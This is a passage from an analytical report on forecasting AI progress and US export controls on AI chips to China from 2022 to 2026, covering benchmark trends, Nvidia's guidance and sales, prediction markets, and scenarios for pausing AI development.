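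A pace of 75 per cent means that something due in 12 months takes 16. This timing error is much smaller than that of most forecasts that underestimated the pace of progress. For example, in August 2025 Todd forecast a FrontierMath score of 32 per cent for the end of 2026 and 97 per cent for 2030. The score was already 40 per cent at the end of 2025 and 94 per cent in September 2026. Todd finds that the heads of AI companies were also somewhat too optimistic, and that what they promised within six months tended to take six to 18.

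Forecasters have not always underestimated AI progress. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) cites a 2021 analysis of 64 resolved AI questions, which found weak and inconclusive evidence of a bias towards expecting faster progress.

### One stretch of history

Most of these outcomes come from the same few years and have related causes. The AI results in the table above are only four of the tournament's 38 resolved questions, and its next large group of questions comes due in 2030. The five benchmarks in the AI Digest survey tend to rise together, so they provide much less evidence than five independent tests would. Sarma and colleagues call for frequent tournaments on milestones six to 24 months away. These would produce more results quickly, but if one new training method raised all the scores, those results would amount to only one surprise.

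Forecasters who tended to give high numbers did well in this period, whatever their reasons. Suppose one forecaster thought a lasting plateau had a 20 per cent chance of starting in any year, and another thought it impossible. Five years without a plateau would favour the second by only about 3 to 1. The second forecaster might have the better record and still give the worse forecast for the sixth year.

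Accuracy over a year or two is also weak evidence of who is right about the long run. In the 2022 tournament, the correlations between forecasters' accuracy on the resolved questions and their beliefs about the risks to humanity by 2100 were all close to zero. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected machines to outdo human workers by 2030 forecast the benchmarks no better than those who expected it later.

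### Halfway between two trends

Todd says many of the forecasts were low because nobody could tell in early 2025 whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so Todd often chose a figure halfway between the old and new trends.

METR's time horizons grow 3.6-fold a year on the old trend and tenfold on the newer one. A forecast of sixfold growth, the midpoint on a logarithmic scale, will be 40 per cent too low after one year and 64 per cent too low after two if the fast trend continues. If the old trend returns, it will be too high by the same factors. Using the midpoint is a sensible way to limit the error when the two trends are equally likely, and averaging did well in the British and American forecasting tests. But it is a mistake to keep giving both trends equal weight as the evidence for one of them grows.

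*Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) describes a forecast that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, soon revised. On 14 January, Cotra forecast that the 50 per cent time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. The long trend implied a little under 20 hours, but Cotra went somewhat higher in case growth had sped up. METR then estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, and within weeks Cotra raised the forecast to over 100 hours.

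Growing from 12 hours in February to 100 in December requires doubling every 108 days, almost exactly the rate METR reported in November. At that rate the horizon would have been about 50 hours when GPT-6 Astra came out, and METR's estimate was about 40. The revised forecast therefore seems to have had the right growth rate but perhaps started too high, since a few tasks strongly influenced the estimate for Opus 4.6. The original forecast's median was clearly too low, but 40 hours was exactly its 80th percentile.

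In August Cotra also scored ten predictions of specific achievements, five given an 80 per cent chance of happening that year and five a 20 per cent chance. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) concludes that achievements were arriving 30 to 50 per cent faster than predicted, and that mathematics was furthest ahead. Several AI systems got a perfect score at that summer's Mathematical Olympiad, but none was close to being able to organize a wedding. Cotra suspects that tasks that are easy to specify for a forecast are also easier for AI, which would make average progress look faster than it is.

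### Reading percentages, and guessing at effort

Test scores mislead people who think of them as a straight line. Todd admits to having treated a rise from 2 to 4 per cent as small, although on a logarithmic scale it is as large as a rise from 10 to 20. Doubling a score stops making sense near the top, so it is better to use the odds of a correct answer, the score divided by its distance from 100. If the odds double every period, a score goes

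2, 4, 8, 14, 25, 40, 57, 72, 84, 91

Suppose a score has just risen by nearly 4 points to 8 per cent. A forecaster who expected the same gain each period would predict about 22 per cent four periods later, but the score would be 57 per cent. Near the top of the scale, the same method gives forecasts that are too high.

The AI Digest forecasters' medians implied that the odds of success would roughly triple on both Cybench and SWE-bench Verified, using o3's score as the starting point for SWE-bench Verified. The odds actually rose 8.5-fold on Cybench and 1.7-fold on SWE-bench Verified. The forecasters were about right on average, but they didn't predict that the odds would rise much more on Cybench.

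Part of the reason is that they misjudged what companies would do. Some thought companies would avoid reporting high Cybench scores, because signs of strong hacking ability would bring scrutiny. Others expected companies to compete hard on SWE-bench Verified, which often features in product announcements, and so to get close to the maximum score within the year. Forecasting a test score therefore means forecasting companies' effort as well as their models' ability. OpenAI reportedly had as many as 10,000 AI agents work together on the Navier-Stokes problem, using many millions of dollars' worth of computing, and extrapolating the scores of single models would not have predicted that decision.

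### The comparison with British productivity

For years, the Office for Budget Responsibility's forecasts were too high because it kept expecting growth to return to an old rate. If AI forecasters made the opposite error, expecting progress to return to an older, slower rate, their forecasts should lie near the old trend, be too low by a wider margin at longer horizons, and stay too low as new data arrive.

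The LEAP panel's answers of spring 2026 fit this well. They implied the old seven-month doubling time more than a year after METR first suggested that growth had sped up, and the forecasts for 2030 implied even slower growth. But between mid-2025 and spring 2026, the panel's superforecasters raised their average rating of AI's importance by 2040 from 7.50 to 7.89 on a ten-point scale, twice the experts' increase. They also now expected the eight-hour horizon in 2028, two years earlier than the experts' forecast.

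Individual AI forecasters adjusted faster than the British forecasters, who took about nine years. Todd had moved to the faster trend by the end of 2025, and Cotra adjusted after one new model. They also had less reason to wait. The British forecasters could attribute weak productivity to a temporary crisis, whereas AI progress had sped up because of a new way of training models, and investment in it was still growing.

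The comparison fails for the AI Digest survey, whose medians were too high on some questions and too low on others, and for mathematics. The researchers in 2024 had no series from which to extrapolate the solution of a Millennium problem, so they had no old average to return to. They had to judge how hard such a problem was for a machine, and a robust forecast would have had no past error to correct until a machine solved one.

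## Export controls on AI chips, 2022 to 2026

Governments can break a trend in AI by changing a rule. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, and it has tightened, loosened and tightened the restrictions again. For each change, a forecaster has to estimate whether it will happen, how long it will last, and whether it will lower the level of China's computing power or slow its growth.

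### Rules and reversals

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, issues the export rules. On 7 October 2022 it began to require a licence for selling China any chip that was both fast at calculating and fast at exchanging data with other chips. The rule covered Nvidia's best products, the A100 and the H100. Nvidia then offered Chinese customers the A800 and the H800, which calculated about as fast but exchanged data more slowly.

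The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) ended the exemption for chips with slower data exchange. Nvidia's next product for China, the H20, had about 15 per cent of the H100's calculating speed.

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that sorted countries into tiers. Companies had until 15 May to comply with most of it, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. Two days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. It also stopped sales of the H20 in April by requiring a licence, then promised in July to grant the licences.

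The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) next replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for exports of the much faster H200 to China. The United States raised tariffs on chips of the same performance at the same time, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026). Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

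The latest change tightened the controls. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes a rule that took effect on 19 November. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the customer is American, and to any data centre, anywhere, that supplies Chinese companies with more than a set amount of computing power. *Nvidia Halts AI Server Shipments to Four Southeast Asian Countries* (Faisal, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that a week later Nvidia's partners Dell and Supermicro told buyers in the four Asian countries that their orders would not ship. It is not publicly known whether the halt is temporary.

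### What Nvidia expected and what it sold

Nvidia has a strong incentive to forecast these rules well, and it publishes its expectations every quarter.

| Turn | What Nvidia expected for the quarter | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| August 2022, first licence requirement | Up to $400 million of sales at risk | Revenue of $5.93 billion, against guidance of $5.9 billion |
| October 2023, wider rules | A large fall in China, more than offset elsewhere | Revenue of $22.1 billion, against guidance of $20 billion |
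| April 2025, H20 licence | Revenue of $45 billion after losing $8 billion of H20 sales | Revenue of $46.7 billion |
| July 2025, H20 licences promised | $2–5 billion of H20 sales if politics allowed | About $50 million |
| January 2026, H200 review eased | No data-centre computing revenue from China, even by the third quarter | $2.4 billion in that quarter |

Nvidia's total revenue met or beat its guidance in the first three cases, even though the rules hurt its business in China. China and the other restricted countries had supplied 20 to 25 per cent of its data-centre revenue before October 2023, and China's share was about 5 per cent a quarter later. Customers elsewhere bought what Chinese customers could not, so Nvidia's total sales showed no structural break.

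The H20 forecast was wrong because it considered only one government. Washington agreed to the sales, but Beijing discouraged companies from buying, and sales came to $50 million, according to BitcoinMiningStock's *NVIDIA Corporation Q3 FY2026 Earnings Call*. The sales needed both governments to agree. If each had a 60 per cent chance of agreeing, independently of the other, the chance of both agreeing would have been 36 per cent.

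Nvidia then used a simpler method, assuming no data-centre computing revenue from China in its forecasts of $78 billion for early 2026 and $108 billion for the quarter to October. The $2.4 billion of H200 sales made that assumption wrong by about 2 per cent of total revenue. On 17 November the company said it had stopped these shipments and had no plans to resume them, so the assumption of zero is right again. This approach resembles the robust forecasts of British productivity. Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026) reports that the quarter's results still beat expectations.

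Beijing again did much to limit sales. AsiaOne reports that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong in November because China had not approved large imports, and that several big internet companies had received about 10,000 each. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so the stored chips had about 40 per cent of the computing power of Colossus 2, the largest known data centre.

### How long a rule lasts

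The 2022 and 2023 rules still form the core of the system, but several later ones were short-lived. The diffusion rule never took practical effect, and the effective ban on the H20 lasted three months. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security extended its controls to companies owned by blacklisted firms. Six weeks later, its *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025) suspended that rule for a year.

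A forecaster who studied the record at the end of 2024 would have concluded that chip controls only get tighter. That was no longer true after the change of administration, because the process that produces the rules had changed. No test on four years of data could have detected this in time.

A rule's expected lifetime matters as much as its severity. A ban that costs $8 billion of sales a quarter would cost $64 billion if it stayed for two years. If the government has a 25 per cent chance of lifting it each quarter, the expected loss over the same two years is about $29 billion. The lower figure assumes that sales return as soon as the ban ends, and the H20 shows that they may not.

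A rule can still have effects after a regulator abandons it. BIS did not formally rescind most of the diffusion rule until November 2026, and Morrison Foerster says that for the eighteen months before that, companies could not be sure which parts still applied. A forecaster can also be wrong without any new rule being made, by assuming that an existing one has lapsed. In May 2026 BIS confirmed that a licence requirement from 2023 still covered the foreign units of Chinese companies, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). Quartz (2026) explains that the issue was whether Chinese AI companies had been obtaining chips through operations in countries such as Malaysia.

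Forecasters had some warning of the November rule, because The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported beforehand that officials were completing limits on Chinese companies' use of chips abroad. But Morrison Foerster says the industry generally anticipated only some of the changes. Closely following the agency that usually writes such rules would have helped less this time, because the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen this happen before.

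### How buyers and sellers adapted

The Lucas critique applies especially strongly to chip controls because the people affected are rich, well informed and determined to get around them. Before October 2022, legal sales of Nvidia's best chips gave a fairly good estimate of China's computing power. After that, every new rule changed what computing power the sales figures left out.

Nvidia first responded to the controls by redesigning its chips. The A800 and H800 appeared within a few months and gave Chinese companies most of what they wanted. DeepSeek trained the model underlying R1 on about 2,000 H800s, though BIS had banned their export to China by the time R1 came out.

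Stockpiling distorts purchase data both before and after a rule takes effect. Suppose Chinese companies normally buy 100 units a quarter. Fearing a ban, they buy 160 in the quarter before it and 40 in the quarter after, then settle at 70. The ban has cut purchases by 30 per cent, but a forecaster who compares the quarters just before and after it finds a fall of 75 per cent. Estimating the new level requires data from well after the break, which is another reason not to trust the first few observations.

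Smuggling is the hardest response to measure. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. BIS rates chips by total processing performance (TPP), a chip's top speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it works on. An H100 scores about 15,800 and an H20 about 2,400. If the smuggled chips were all H100s, the median estimate comes to 2.2 billion TPP. A million H20s, roughly what analysts expected Nvidia to sell in China in 2024, comes to 2.4 billion. Smuggling may therefore have roughly doubled China's supply of Nvidia computing power or, at the low end of the range, added less than a tenth to it.

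AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) quotes a Bloomberg finding from late November that at least two Chinese data centres were running Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the US government has not approved for China.

Chinese companies could also rent computing power from chips abroad, which did not count as exports to China. The November rule limits this to 12 million TPP, or about 760 H200s, per data centre or group of linked data centres. At a third of their top speed, 760 H200s can still perform about 2 × 10²⁴ calculations in three months, which is on the scale of the run that produced the model underlying R1. Data centres that already supply more than the limit to Chinese companies have 90 days from 19 November to get a licence.

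The last response is for China to make its own chips. A US official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. In May 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had called the controls a failure, saying they had taken away Nvidia's market and pushed Chinese companies to build rivals. Supporters of the controls often cite DeepSeek's founder, who said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

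Both sides can be right because they are talking about different periods. A ban can leave a company short of chips now and give it better domestic suppliers in five years. Beijing's refusal to let in H200s that Chinese companies want suggests that it expects this and will accept a shortage to get it. The refusal also means that part of the 2026 shortage is China's own choice, so attributing all of it to American rules overestimates their effect.

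### Level or growth

If China had kept a fifth of Nvidia's sales, it would now be buying over $20 billion of chips a quarter. Licensed sales to China in the best recent quarter were $2.4 billion. The difference is an upper limit on the effect of the controls, since it ignores smuggled, rented and domestic chips, as well as Beijing's restrictions.

The effect on a forecast depends on the kind of break. New AI computing power grows about 2.5-fold a year worldwide. If the controls permanently halve China's additions, a level shift, Chinese companies stay about nine months behind where they would have been. If the controls instead cut the annual growth of those additions from 2.5-fold to 1.8-fold, a change of slope, the additions are half of what they would have been after two years and a fifth after five. In the first two years nobody could tell these cases apart with estimates of smuggling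 as wide as the ones above. Legal sales alone would suggest a change of slope, because they have been small and erratic while Nvidia's total revenue doubled in a year. The workarounds make a level shift more likely. Choosing between the two would be a guess, so a forecast of Chinese AI should include both.

### Prices that bear on AI policy

Option prices gave economists a rough probability that the Swiss franc floor would break. The nearest equivalent for chip controls is Nvidia's share price, which fell 8 per cent after the licence requirement of August 2022, 5 per cent after the rules of October 2023, 2 per cent after the diffusion rule and 7 per cent after the licence requirement for the H20 chip. Within six months of each fall, the shares traded above their price before the fall.

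Nvidia's share price fall in April 2025 cut its market value by nearly $190 billion, more than thirty times the $5.5 billion charge it had just announced. The whole market also fell that day on fears of a trade war. A forecaster cannot use one price to separate a rule's likelihood from its duration and severity. Ignoring interest, the drop is consistent with a guaranteed loss of $19 billion in profit a year for ten years, an even chance of losing $38 billion a year for ten years, or a guaranteed loss of $38 billion a year for five years.

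Options on Nvidia's shares are a poorer guide than the franc puts were, because they also pay out when earnings disappoint or investors lose interest in AI. These events can also overlap. Within about a week in November 2026, Nvidia's chief executive resigned, the government published the remote-access rule, and Nvidia reported its results and ended H200 sales to China.

Prediction markets come closer to an option on a policy, because a contract pays a dollar if a defined event happens by a set date. Their weakness is that they are small. Orrery's *The market moved* shows a price of 31 cents on the US government removing public access to another Anthropic model in 2026, with only $10,400 traded. A trader who knew the true chance was 10 per cent could earn very little by correcting that price.

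The wording of a contract also matters. Under the terms of Polymarket Explorer's *Claude Fable 5 restored for US customers by…?* (2026), a return of the model counts even if Anthropic still excludes customers of some nationalities, so the contract could pay out while part of the restriction remained.

On 10 October 2026 Polymarket traders put a 40 per cent chance on Anthropic pausing AI training by the end of the month (24/7 Wall St., *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month*, 2026). If the daily chance stayed the same, the probability of a pause by the end of the year would be about 86 per cent. Either traders expected a decision specifically in October, or the price was too high.

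A falling price need not reflect news. A question on the play-money site Manifold asked whether OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic would announce a pause in large training runs for safety reasons before 2026. The price was 12 per cent at one point and 4 per cent at another, when the question had slightly more traders. If the monthly chance of an announcement never changed, the price would drop from 12 to 4 per cent once two-thirds of the remaining time had passed.

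### Scenarios for slowing AI down

Two proposals from late 2026, neither of which is law, would restrict AI development within the United States. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for giving the government power to block risky training and for waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September would ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development.

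There are no past data on the effects of such rules, so a forecaster has to work from scenarios. METR's time horizon grows tenfold in a year if it doubles every 110 days. In one scenario, a company builds a much stronger model twice a year and waits 75 days each time.

| Scenario | Growth of the time horizon in a year |
|---|---|
| No new rule | 10-fold |
| Waits apply, and people and older models carry on working | at least 6.8-fold |
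| Waits apply, and all progress stops during them | 3.9-fold |
| A full pause that every country observes | none |

The second row assumes that AI's help makes progress about 1.7 times as fast, an estimate based on METR's figures on Anthropic, and that all of this help disappears during a wait. Older models would still help, so the true slowdown would be smaller.

A forecaster who gives the first row an 80 per cent chance, the second 15 and the last 5 gets an average of 3.1 doublings, or 8.4-fold growth. This average is close to the forecast without any rule, and it does not show the 5 per cent chance of no growth.

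The record of chip controls suggests two more scenarios. In one, the government adopts a rule and drops it within months, as it did with the diffusion rule, so the yearly figure hardly moves. In the other, companies adapt by releasing more, smaller improvements, none of which counts as a much stronger model. Nvidia did something similar when it designed chips to fall just under BIS's limits. Chinese companies could also continue during a US pause, at a pace that would depend partly on the chip controls.

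BIS can adopt a rule faster than Congress can pass a bill. The November rule took effect the day BIS published it, whereas a bill needs the approval of both houses and the president's signature. A forecaster should therefore give executive action more weight than legislation over the next few months, and can test that judgement soon. Comments on the remote-access rule close on 19 January 2027, and the 90-day period for existing data centres ends on 17 February. A forecaster who now assigns probabilities to BIS enforcing, relaxing or postponing that February deadline can score them within three months.
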